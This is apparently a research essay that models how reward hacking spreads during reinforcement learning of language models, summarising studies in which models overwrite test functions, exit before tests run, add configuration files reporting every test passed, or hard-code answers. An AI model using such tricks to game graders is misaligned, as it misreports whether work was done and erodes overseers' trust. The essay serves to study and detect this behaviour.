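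The three-arm model gives the same ordering. A cap of 10 limits the rewarded honest success rate to about 4%. At that rate, working rewrites reach half of all responses at about time 80, compared with 122 at a rate of 15%, and rewriting never drops below about 34%. If honest attempts succeed half the time, working rewrites don't reach half of all responses until roughly time 800. The larger honest reward reduces the advantage of cheating, and the rapid growth of the honest arm also pushes working rewrites down to about 0.3% before they start to increase.

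That long delay makes "never relapsed" hard to interpret. On the scale used above, time 800 falls between step 150 and just after step 200, so a run of 200 steps could end before the relapse or include only its beginning. A longer run would test the bandit's prediction that Phi-4-mini would eventually relapse unless its honest success rate reached 100%.

### The same loophole with a rarer start

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a different pattern in a similar environment. It describes training Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems with the same loophole and almost the same settings. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of responses, a rate of about one response every four training steps. The exploit took hold after about 80 to 100 steps in every run without countermeasures. Attempts and successes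 rose together, with no early burst of failures and no decline.

The three-arm model would predict this difference. With few failing rewrites at the start, there is no early decline, and a rarer working variant takes longer to spread. However, the language models also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting rate. Wu and Tang also trained Qwen3-4B in their own environment, and it cheated on 79% of test problems by the end, the same figure as in *Steering RL Training*. They report only its final scores, but its training curve would show whether the early failures came from the environment or from the older models.

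Neither source gives enough detail to compare the variation between seeds precisely. Wu and Tang report the same three phases in all their runs but don't give the onset steps for each run. The LessWrong post reports three seeds per condition, with large differences mainly in the runs with countermeasures. Most of those runs ended either with almost no cheating or with a jump to 40% to 60%.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used a later version of the benchmark with ten seeds, and varied the difficulty of the problems while keeping the training set the same size. The untrained model solved 20% of the hard set and 49% of the easy set. Cheating took over in all ten runs on the hard set but in only 60% of runs on the easy set, where it came about 70 steps later on average. Chance therefore seems to matter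 more when honest attempts earn reward more often.

Wong and colleagues also extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps and saw only minor changes in the cheating rate. This counts against the bandit model's prediction that easier problems only delay the exploit. Perhaps the language model became good enough at the problems that most of the incentive to cheat disappeared, or the exploit became too rare to sample.

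### Did honest practice improve the exploit?

Wu and Tang suggest that honest attempts during the retreat seem to have refined the model's understanding of what counts as passable output, which made its later cheating more effective. This cannot happen in a bandit with separate arms, because rewarding an honest attempt changes the honest arm's logit but not the logit of the working rewrite.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* offers a way to make the difference precise. It asks when exploits gain ground on correct solutions among the responses that a grader accepts. For each group of responses, let s be the direction in parameter space that raises the group's log-probability fastest, and let q be the exploits' share of accepted responses. Under the plain gradient, that share grows when

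(s_exploit − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + q‖s_exploit − s_correct‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative. The first, called correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when a change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct ones.

In the three-arm model, leakage equals minus the share of rejected responses that are failing rewrites. It starts at about −0.55 and rises to about −0.09 by time 80, but it can never be positive. Working rewrites begin to gain on honest successes at about time 34, when most failing rewrites have gone. The retreat therefore helps the exploit grow later, but nothing about cheating is learned from honest work. Wu and Tang's suggestion requires positive leakage, which only shared parameters can produce.

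These results do not settle the question. The code from steps 5 and 100 shows that the strategy changed, but it would look the same if the later strategy had been present but rare all along. Measuring the rate of print-only rewrites between steps 10 and 25 would help. If the strategies are separate arms, that rate should barely change at first, then rise faster as print-only rewrites accumulate their own rewards. A more direct test would leave working rewrites out of the updates until step 25 and check whether they became more common anyway.

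Wong and colleagues ran something close to that second test, using a perfect detector to remove every successful exploit from the update. If the arms had been separate, the exploit's logit would never have moved, and its rate could only have drifted slightly as other arms changed. But cheating emerged in four of ten runs. The detector did not remove correct solutions that also overwrote the test function. These earned full reward, so the model learned to overwrite the tests and kept doing so when its solution was wrong.

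This is good evidence that the arms share parameters in an environment very like Wu and Tang's. It supports their specific suggestion less well, because the habit spread through correct answers that already contained the overwrite rather than through ordinary honest work. Sharing parameters can also work against an exploit. Both kinds of rewrite begin by defining run_tests(), so when training discouraged the failing kind, it probably made the working kind rarer too, which may have prolonged the retreat.

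### Attempts and successes

A developer who counted only attempts in Wu and Tang's runs would have wrongly concluded at step 15 that training had removed rewriting, because it had been common and was now rare. In the three-arm model, rewrites fall from about 130 per step to 24 by time 80, but exposure rises because the number that earn the full reward doubles from about 2.6 to 5.

Counting only successes can understate how often a model tries to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues measured cheating among responses that passed the visible tests, which leaves out every failed attempt. Their rates were lower on LeetCode than on an easier set of problems, and they attribute this to the exploit being harder to carry out there. A low rate could come from a model that rarely tries to cheat or from one that often tries and fails, and those two models might behave very differently after a little more training.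 The 0.09% in *Steering RL Training* includes failed attempts, so it avoids this problem but could overstate the exploit's initial exposure.

An exploit can spread even if it rarely works. In one of the LessWrong runs, a simulated detector with 90% accuracy removed the test reward from nine in ten exploits. The average exploit still earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8, more than the 0.5 that an incorrect solution earned, and cheating took over. In the three-arm model, rewriting as a whole stops declining once about a fifth of rewrites work.

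The share of attempts that succeed may therefore give an earlier warning than either count. In the model, it rises from 2% to 11% by time 50, when the total number of rewrites is still falling and more than half the run remains before the relapse. A developer could track this share by recording, for each rollout, whether the language model defined its own test function and whether that function let a wrong solution pass.

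## Many coding problems, one model: how far an exploit spreads between prompts

Wong and colleagues' model learned to overwrite the tests when its solutions were correct, then did the same when they were wrong. An exploit can spread from one coding problem to another in a similar way. The simple models treat either each problem as a separate bandit or the whole training run as one large bandit. Real training falls somewhere between the two, and where it falls affects how long the exploit's rise is delayed and how abrupt it is.

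### How an update on one problem affects another

Suppose a model trains on N problems with a plain gradient. Let pᵢ be the exploit's probability on problem i, ℓᵢ its log-odds there and Dᵢ its reward gap. If each update averages over all the problems, then

dℓᵢ/dt = (1/N) Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ Dⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

Dⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is the push from problem j. The overlap Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the gradients of ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ with respect to the model's parameters. When it is positive, rewarding the exploit on problem j also makes it more likely on problem i. When it is zero, the two problems do not affect each other, and when it is negative, rewarding the exploit on one makes it less likely on the other. If only the exploit makes the reward vary, group normalization changes the push to √(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)), but the overlaps enter in the same way.

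Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the general form of this coupling. In their equation, the effect of one training example on the model's predictions for another is a product of three terms: the current predictions on the second example, the overlap between the two examples' gradients, and the push that the first example gives to the model's outputs. In their example of a small network that reads handwritten digits, training on a 4 makes the network more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4, but hardly changes its answer for a digit that looks different. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, extends the equation to reinforcement learning, where it sums over all the training prompts and weights each response by its reward. *TraPO* (2025) derives how a GRPO update on one question changes the probability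 of a response to another.

If each problem has its own two logits, Kᵢᵢ is 2 and every other overlap is zero. Each problem then follows the plain gradient rule, but N times more slowly, because its gradient makes up only 1/N of the update. If Kᵢⱼ is 2 for every pair, all the log-odds move together, and if the starting rates are also equal, each problem follows the plain rule at full speed. Modeling a whole run as one bandit therefore means assuming full overlap.

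Now suppose every pair of different problems overlaps by the same fraction c of the maximum. An exploit with equal rates across all N problems then spreads at (1 + (N − 1)c)/N of its speed with full overlap. With 1,000 problems and an overlap of 5%, that is about 5% of the speed with full overlap, but 51 times the speed with none. Beyond a few hundred problems, adding more hardly changes the delay, which is about 1/c times the delay with full overlap.

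The right value of c for an exploit is unknown. Tomihari measured a related quantity, the cosine similarity between a model's internal features for different prompts and responses. It averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means an identical direction. Feature similarity is only one of the two parts of the overlap in his equation. When features are similar across contexts, rewarding a response makes its tokens more likely in all of them, even where they don't fit. An exploit that uses the same few lines on every problem should benefit from this more than honest solutions, which differ from problem to problem.

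The evidence on how ordinary skills spread is better. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) describes three models trained on grade-school mathematics and tested on eight other sets of problems. Most scores improved and a few fell slightly, but the size of the gain depended strongly on how far the test problems were from the training problems. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that one update direction may fit some prompts well and others poorly. Overlap probably falls with distance, so a single value of c is a simplification.

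### Pooled and separate discovery

Suppose each training step samples eight rollouts on each of 100 problems, and each rollout has a 0.1% chance of producing an exploit. The exploit then appears about once every 125 steps on any one problem, but 0.8 times per step across the whole batch. In Lyu and colleagues' two-family runs, an exploit took off after the equivalent of about 200 rewards at its initial rate. Reaching 200 rewards would take 250 steps if learning transferred fully between the problems, but 25,000 steps if none transferred, because each problem would need 200 rewards of its own.

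Chance also matters more when the problems are separate. Half of them would have produced their first exploit by step 87, but a tenth would still have produced none by step 288. If a single reward were enough to make a problem's exploit dominant, the average rate would rise smoothly from the start and gradually level off, even though each problem's own rate jumped.

Differences in starting rate spread the jumps out further. In the table below, the 100 problems have starting rates evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01% to 1%. The times come from integrating the coupled equation with D = 1 and are in the same units as those in the table of growth rules.

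| Overlap | Average rate reaches 10% | 50% | 90% | Climb from 10% to 90% ÷ wait to 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8,400 | 51,000 | 316,000 | 6 |
| Full | 236 | 247 | 257 | 0.09 |

The exploit reaches half of all responses about 200 times sooner with full overlap than with none, and the climb is short compared with the wait. With no overlap, the climb lasts six times as long as the wait, because the exploit takes so long to become common on problems where its starting rate is low. A smooth average curve is therefore weak evidence that an exploit is spreading gradually on any one problem. Plotting the rate for each problem separately would show whether it is.

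Full overlap also gives a few problems great influence over the rest. In this example, the 10% of problems with the highest starting rates supply 37% of the early exploits. Removing them would lengthen the wait by about 40%, even though the exploit would still work on all the others.

*SimHack* (2026), a study of how to predict the onset of hacking before training, offers some evidence that problems affect one another. Changing the order of the training prompts shifted the onset considerably, and an easy-to-difficult order led to earlier hacking than many other orders. The paper tentatively attributes this to the grouping of hard prompts late in training, where correct solutions are rare and compete less with exploits. If every prompt were a separate bandit, order should matter much less, although a batch of hard prompts would probably still contain more exploits. More rollouts per prompt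 could also bring the onset forward, because a rare exploit has to appear in a group before training can reward it. *Predictable GRPO* found that quadrupling the rollouts left average transfer on mathematics largely unchanged, but the model already solved many of those problems.

### Twenty-six loopholes instead of one

A developer can reduce the overlap by giving different problems different flaws. *Investigating reward hacking*, a report from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes such a testbed, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed grader, and one secure grader serves as a check. The exploits range from trivial ones, such as inserting a particular string as a comment, to difficult ones, such as changing the test inputs before the grader computes the expected outputs from them. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised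 as specifications, logs or error messages, from which a model could in principle work out the flaw.

The researchers trained Qwen 3 models on these problems, mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. They varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of attempts, but the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless prompted to look for exploits. The researchers measured hacking as the gap between the flawed and secure graders' rewards, and in one run this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even that overstates how much the model learned to hack, because many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that the flawed grader missed.

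By comparison, Wong and colleagues' smaller model from the same family needed only 80 to 100 steps in an environment where one exploit worked on every problem. If learning transferred fully between problems with the same loophole but not between different loopholes, 26 equally common types would make the delay 26 times as long, or roughly 2,000 to 2,600 steps. The average curve would also become a series of small jumps, one for each type. The two environments differ in many other ways, including how hard the exploits are to find, so the comparison shows only that the effect of reduced sharing could be large enough to explain the result.

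EleutherAI then measured spread between exploit types more directly by fine-tuning four models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types and testing them on the other 13. When asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen.

So the two models were about equally able to find unfamiliar exploits but differed greatly in their tendency to use them. In Qwen, that tendency seems to have stayed tied to prompts that asked for exploits, and EleutherAI speculates that this also helps explain why ordinary training prompts brought so little hacking. With a few exceptions, fine-tuning made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, so it seems to have spread a willingness to cheat more than a new skill. However,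 fine-tuning on examples is not reinforcement learning, and the comparison involves only one model from each family.

### Three tricks that work on every problem

In environments at the other extreme, a few exploits work on every problem. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, in which Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from its own production environments. The models could end the program before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that reports every test as passed. The experimenters described these exploits to the models either in the prompt or in synthetic documents used for earlier training. The models that learned to hack also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious users.

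In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated these experiments at the UK AI Security Institute with open models and public programming problems. They trained Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. When the prompt described the tricks but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack under most KL penalty settings. When the models learned about the tricks only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack in both of their runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Combining the documents with the prompt made all four models hack.

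These differences fit the idea that an exploit has to be common enough at the start. Before reinforcement learning, models trained on the documents hacked at a tiny but nonzero rate when the prompt gave no hints, whereas the original models never did. Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration in the document-only runs, partly by sampling more rollouts per prompt. In a separate comparison of six prompts with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, hacking came first when the prompt requested it and last when the prompt discouraged it. (The GPT-OSS result also has another possible cause. The Olmo models started from checkpoints without any assistant training, while the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's.)

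One result fits none of the simple models. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to nearly zero after the model had learned to hack, and the model learned to hack again with further training, more robustly than before. The first hacks had been earning reward, unlike the early exploits in Wu and Tang's runs. Golechha and colleagues have no explanation and do not rule out a fault in the training.

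Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used the same three tricks with four other models and 1,461 hard programming problems. All four learned to hack over 500 steps, both with descriptions in the prompt and with synthetic documents alone. Telling the models not to hack delayed the hacking and reduced it slightly.

The models in the document-only runs settled on different tricks. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the program early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly added a configuration file. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also used early exit, but it started later in training and did so less often. When the prompt described all three tricks, every model mainly used early exit, so an inability to use the other tricks does not seem to explain why Qwen2.5-Coder-14B favored the configuration file. A more likely reason is that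 it already used the configuration file more often than the other tricks after reading the documents, but Hu and colleagues do not give the starting rate of each trick, so this is a guess.

One of the three tricks often dominated, which suggests that each reward mostly strengthened the particular code that had earned it. If training had spread only a general tendency to hack, all three should have become more common together. The coupled equation predicts this dominance when the same code works on all 1,461 problems, because every problem then reinforces that code.

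### When no single trick works everywhere

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two much larger models, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 (an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot), on a more varied set of environments. These included modified versions of existing software tasks and new tasks built to require different exploits. Neither the prompts nor any synthetic documents told the models about the exploits.

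Both models learned to hack. Yudelson and Ivanov started with environments that encouraged exploration and changed the mix as the models mastered some of them. This curriculum helps only if what the model learns in one environment carries over to others. Kimi hacked in other environments but never discovered the exploit in SWE-Fixer, so carryover was incomplete even within the training set. Yudelson and Ivanov note that Kimi started with a lower propensity to hack and was harder to train.

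The models also found exploits that worked across varied problems. In one environment, each problem ran its tests differently, so overwriting a test file or returning a stored answer would work on only some of them. GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the test commands with a dummy that always reported success, which worked on every problem. Kimi found a universal exploit too. Neither became the dominant exploit, though Yudelson and Ivanov think a longer run might have changed this. In the coupled equation, every problem contributes to a universal exploit's growth, which gives it an advantage that its reward in any one rollout does not reflect.

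Outside the training environments, the trained models attempted exploits much more often than the original models did. For instance, they cheated in a chess environment and on tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions. In one unfamiliar environment, a model could speed up a calculation by obtaining extra processors. Its hacking increased steadily as it trained in other environments, and it found another exploit, computing the answers before the timer started. A gradual increase like this could be useful to developers. EleutherAI proposes adding easily hackable problems to an evaluation set as "canaries" that reveal when hacking emerges, which should work if the canaries overlap enough with the exploits in training.

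The spread had clear limits, however. In some environments that resembled the training ones, the models missed exploits that Yudelson and Ivanov expected them to find every time. They often stopped after trying their first approach. In a maze task, the model could read the file that defined the reward, and it exploited that file the few times it looked. On tests of broader misbehavior, including those that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, the trained models scored close to zero or no worse than before training. Golechha and colleagues' hacking models misbehaved substantially on some tests and little on others.

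Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found a similarly uneven pattern when they trained GPT-OSS 20B on some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. They tested it on programming problems with impossible tests, which a model can pass only by cheating or by writing special cases. Its hacking rate rose from 3% to 38% on short programming problems, but only slightly on larger software repairs and on single-turn tasks mostly unlike the training environments. Versions of the model that had first learned written rules against cheating still learned to hack on the coding tests, but they hacked less than the ordinary model on the single-turn tasks.

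The same researchers also ran an experiment in which the test prompts differed from the training prompts by clearer degrees. They rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and its rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code and barely at all for requests rewritten as a story. Training also penalized harmful answers to requests in their original wording, which probably narrowed the spread.

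### A particular trick or a general tendency

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that their models learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them, not a general drive to earn reward. They expected such a drive to increase gaming fairly evenly wherever a model could game a score, but the increases were very uneven. They acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a more consistent drive.

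Khalifa and colleagues' results with arithmetic puzzles point more toward a general tendency. After training, they gave ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark to three models, including Qwen2.5-7B, which had learned to rewrite the test file. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated had risen from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On these problems the models cheated by hard-coding answers from the visible tests, so Khalifa and colleagues argue that the models had generalized a disposition to exploit rewards rather than a specific technique.

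The increase is large, but the change of technique is weaker evidence than it seems. The AI monitor used to identify cheating checked only for copied test values and hard-coded return values, so it could find only that kind of cheating. The two techniques are also similar, since the rewritten test file always returned "True". The models may have generalized the narrower habit of returning a constant instead of calculating the result.

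A trick and a tendency can also spread together, in proportions that depend on the environment. Suppose the gradient for an exploit has three independent parts: one common to all exploits (such as attending to the grader instead of the task), one specific to the trick, and one specific to the problem. As a guess, let the common part account for 10% of the gradient's squared length and the trick part for 50%. The gradients for two problems then overlap by 60% if the problems share a trick and by 10% if they don't. With many problems and equally common tricks, the coupled equation gives the following.

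| Number of tricks needed | Average overlap | Early growth due to the general part | Delay relative to one trick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 17% | 1 |
| 3 | 27% | 38% | 2.3 |
| 26 | 12% | 84% | 5 |

When one trick works on every problem, it spreads quickly, and a general tendency to hack adds little to its growth. When the problems require many different tricks, hacking takes longer to spread, but most of its growth comes from what the tricks have in common. A model trained on such problems should therefore be more likely to try exploits that it never saw in training. In this case, an arm of the bandit is closer to a whole policy, which may produce a different exploit on each problem, than to a single trick.

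Golechha and colleagues similarly suggest that a model can memorize a few exploits, but that a large variety would push it to learn general reward-seeking. Yudelson and Ivanov consider the opposite possibility, that a model with one or two easy exploits comes to see itself as a cheater, while a model with many just learns separate techniques. They found only limited spread after varied training, which is some evidence against Golechha and colleagues' view. The result does not settle the question, because nearly all their environments involved software and the models still found some exploits that worked across problems.

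Anyone with an open model and a handful of these environments could measure the overlap. Starting from the untrained model, they would reward one exploit on one problem for a single update, then check how the log-odds changed for the same exploit on other problems and for different exploits on the same and other problems. Repeating this over many pairs would give an estimate of Kᵢⱼ and show how much of the overlap is between different exploits. Repeating it later in training would show whether the overlap stays fixed, as the calculations here assume, or grows as the model learns to hack.

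## Two policies in one model: when the arm is a way of behaving

The bandit picture is easiest to defend if an arm is a whole policy, meaning a rule for how to act in each kind of situation, for example "solve the problem if the tests look thorough, and hard-code the answers if they don't". A policy can produce different text on every prompt and still count as one arm. If training changes only how often the model follows each policy, the equations for a few arms could describe a run with thousands of prompts.

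Barzdukas and colleagues call this process policy selection. They write the model's behavior as a weighted average of fixed policies, Σ wᵢπᵢ, in which training changes the weights wᵢ but not the policies πᵢ. They then built language models to fit this description and tested whether reinforcement learning affected them as the description predicts.

### Alice and Bob

Their main experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each question carried the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The experimenters fine-tuned the model on replies from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Every reply begins with the character's name. After fine-tuning on 1,500 of these replies, half from each character, the model began its replies with each name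 about half the time under either label.

The experimenters then trained the model with GRPO on questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. Alice's probability rose to 1. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. The questions under the two labels were the same, and the original Gemma's accuracy on them was 0.65, so the model had not lost the ability to answer. When the experimenters trained on label B instead, Bob came to dominate and accuracy under label A fell to 0.

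This is a problem for predictions based on exposure. No question with label B appeared in training, so refusing under B never earned a reward, but the refusal rate under B still rose from about half to 100%. An exploit could spread in the same way, with zero exposure throughout, if it belonged to a policy that also performed well on the training prompts.

### Two equally good exploits

Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that, under the plain softmax gradient, fixed policies that earn less than the best one disappear, and any initial lead among policies that tie for best grows.

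The proof replaces each policy's logit with v = e^(−logit), so that a policy's share is proportional to 1/v. Under the plain gradient, a policy with average reward r then follows

dv/dt = −(r − R)/Z,

where R is the model's average reward and Z is the sum of 1/v over all policies. The policy's own share has dropped out of the equation, which makes any two policies easy to compare. If one earns less than the other, its v pulls away from the other's at a speed equal to the reward difference divided by Z. The harder part of the proof shows that this gap grows without limit. The best policy's v never rises, so the worse policy's share goes to zero.

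If two policies tie for best, the difference between their v's stays at its initial value, c. The ratio of the larger share to the smaller is 1 + c/v, where v is that of the policy with the larger share. As long as some worse policy remains, v falls and the ratio rises. Under the replicator equation, by contrast, each logit grows at a rate equal to its policy's reward, so the ratio between the shares of two equally rewarded policies stays constant.

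Suppose two exploits each earn a reward of 1 and start with probabilities of 2% and 1%, and everything else is a single arm that earns nothing. Their v's can start at 50 and 100, and the difference stays at 50. When the leader's v has fallen to 10, the other's is 60, so the ratio of their probabilities has grown from 2:1 to 6:1.

| Both exploits together | Time (plain gradient) | Shares under the plain gradient | Shares under the replicator equation |
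| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 0 | 2% and 1% | 2% and 1% |
| 10% | 16 | 7.3% and 2.7% | 6.7% and 3.3% |
| 50% | 24 | 43% and 7% | 33% and 17% |
| 90% | 32 | 85% and 5% | 60% and 30% |
| 99% | 81 | 97% and 2% | 66% and 33% |

(As in the three-arm model of test rewriting, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes only the times.)

The smaller exploit climbs to about 7% and then declines, although it earns more than the average response the whole time. A developer who saw this decline could easily conclude that training was discouraging the exploit. The table is also relevant to Hu and colleagues' runs, where one of three coding tricks often dominated. The replicator equation can produce that result only if one trick starts far ahead, while the plain gradient needs only a modest lead.

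Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leading policy eventually gets all the probability. In their model it does. The logits' rates of change sum to zero, so the product of all the v's is constant. The v's of the worse policies go to infinity, so the v of at least one tied policy must go to zero. Because the differences between the tied v's are fixed, only the smallest v, the leader's, can reach zero. The last stage is slow, with the lead growing roughly as the square root of time.

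These results describe average updates. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a similar result for sampled rollouts. Without a KL penalty, and with small enough steps, a bandit trained by REINFORCE or GRPO ends up on a single arm with probability 1. Sampling also means the arm that leads at the start may not win. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) started a small simulated policy with equal probabilities on three correct outputs, and GRPO amplified whichever one it happened to sample more often. Geodesic's post *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* reports the same effect in simulations, where the final policies varied less with larger batches and smaller steps.

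Lochab and colleagues regard this collapse as a defect, because a model that can solve a problem in several ways should keep all of them. Their remedy gives extra weight to rare correct responses. But a flawed grader marks exploits as correct, so this remedy would probably also help a rare exploit spread sooner.

### Checking that the policies stayed fixed

If training changes only the weights on the two policies, the model's accuracy should equal the answering policy's share of replies multiplied by that policy's own accuracy. In the main experiment, Alice went from half to all of the replies under label A, so accuracy there should have doubled, but it did not. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute this to their evaluation, which always took the model's most likely next word and so exaggerated small imbalances between the two names. In a preliminary rerun with ordinary sampling, accuracy rose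 from 0.30 to 0.60.

Accuracy on the trained label roughly doubled in three other models, even with the original evaluation. It rose from 38% to 79% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 31% to 65% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 46% to 92% in Gemma 3 27B. Accuracy on the other label fell to zero in all three.

Two further variants allow a closer check. In the first, the experimenters dropped the labels and used ARC-Easy questions for Alice and questions from RACE-Middle, a reading test, for Bob. In the second, they dropped the names. One policy reasoned in English and answered under label A, while the other reasoned in Chinese and answered under label B. The predictions below assume that Alice and Bob began with equal shares of the replies and that Bob ended with all of them. For the language experiment, the predictions use the measured share of each language.

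| Test questions | Accuracy of the policy that answers | Before: predicted, observed | After: predicted, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RACE-Middle (trained) | 34% | 17%, 17% | 34%, 34% |
| ARC-Easy (not trained) | 73% | 36%, 37% | 0%, 0% |
| Label B (trained), Chinese reasoning | 88% | 37%, 38% | 85%, 87% |
| Label A (not trained), English reasoning | 90% | 54%, 55% | 5%, 11% |

The fit is very good. The one visible miss, 11% instead of 5%, is about as large as the variation between seeds. So in these models, reinforcement learning changed how often each policy appeared but barely changed the policies themselves.

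The language experiment also gives a rough measure of the overlap between prompts. Training on prompts with label B raised the share of Chinese reasoning from 42% to 97% on those prompts, and from 40% to 95% on the untrained prompts with label A. In log-odds, the increase on the untrained prompts was nearly 90% as large as on the trained ones, so treating the whole run as one bandit was close to correct.

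In another variant, the wrong character gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. Alice still took over, and accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0.15, so the result does not depend on refusal, an unusually easy way to fail.

### Twenty policies and four years

A larger experiment used six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the other three. The experimenters trained on labels A, D and F. Nine policies answered under two of these labels, and only one answered under all three. That policy's probability started out similar to that of many others and rose to 1. Accuracy went to about 60% on the trained labels and to zero on the other three.

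In the last experiment, the labels were years from 2024 to 2027. Three policies each answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. The fine-tuning data was 80% Cutoff-2024, 15% Cutoff-2025 and 5% Cutoff-2026. Training on 2025 questions brought Cutoff-2025 to 81% of replies, and further training on 2026 questions brought Cutoff-2026 to 96%. Each round improved accuracy on the year being trained, but accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero.

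In the first round, Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 earned equal reward because both answer 2025 questions. Cutoff-2026 would have kept working for a year longer, but this earned it no extra reward, and the policy with the larger starting share ended up dominant. If the two began in the 3:1 ratio of the fine-tuning data, Cutoff-2025 could have reached at most 75% under the replicator equation. It reached 81%, which is weak evidence that its lead widened, as the gradient rules predict.

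No policy in the mixture answered 2027 questions, so reweighting the policies alone could not raise the 2027 result above zero. The zero is still informative because it shows that training did not extend any policy by a year. Barzdukas and colleagues compare the result to a developer who keeps retraining a model on its latest failures and gains little on the next ones.

None of these experiments tests the predictions about delay, because the winning policies started at rates of roughly 5% to 50%. The same setup could test them if the model were first fine-tuned with Alice in 1%, 0.3% or 0.1% of replies. Timing her rise on label A would then show which growth rule applies when a policy's starting rate and reward are both known.

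### When training can mix and improve the policies

The results are clean in large part because of how the experimenters built the models. Most replies opened with a name, so a single word set the policy for the rest of the reply. An exploit in a coding model has no such marker. Barzdukas and colleagues found the language version harder to set up and had difficulty combining their variants into a single, more natural experiment. The training prompts also came from only one side, so nothing in training favored being Alice on some prompts and Bob on others.

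Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, ran an experiment in which it did. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on arithmetic puzzles in an invented notation. Some puzzles gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Each worked solution used either forward reasoning from the start or backward reasoning from the end, chosen at random. Forward reasoning suits the first kind of puzzle, and backward reasoning the second.

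A model with one fixed weight for each method could score no higher than its best method would score on all the puzzles. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, models that could use only forward reasoning scored 58%, and those that could use only backward reasoning scored 51%. The model that could use both scored 96%, because it learned to use each method on the puzzles that method suited. Similarly, if the Alice and Bob model trained equally on both labels, each character would earn the same average reward, so the fixed-policy equations would predict no change. But a real model would probably become Alice under label A and Bob under label B.

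When Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 90% of the training puzzles the forward kind, about 90% of the responses came to use forward reasoning. An exploit that levels off at 40% of rollouts may likewise appear in every rollout on the 40% of problems where it works best.

Training also improved the methods themselves. The backward-only model had a single method, but its accuracy on hard puzzles suited to that method rose from 39% to 96%. This happened only when the training puzzles were harder than those used in fine-tuning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge in any run.

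Mixtures can also arise without deliberate fine-tuning on rival policies. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematical text that included several collections of worked solutions, each in its own recognizable format. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems then drove each model toward a single format, usually the most accurate one. In one model, a format that began at 28% of responses overtook a less accurate one that began at 62%. A second model, which had seen twice as much of the less accurate format in pretraining, began with similar shares, but the less accurate format took over and overall accuracy suffered.

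When policies are fixed, a worse one can still lead for a while, as honest attempts did in the three-arm model. But that does not explain why Zhao and colleagues' two models went in opposite directions from similar starting shares. The extra pretraining may have made the less accurate format easier to improve.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a mathematical model of how reward-seeking might emerge, adds this kind of improvement to the bandit. Each policy has a share and a skill, and its skill grows faster the more the model uses it. A policy that starts with no advantage in reward can then win because it learns faster. The post presents this as a toy model, and nobody has yet fitted it to a training run.

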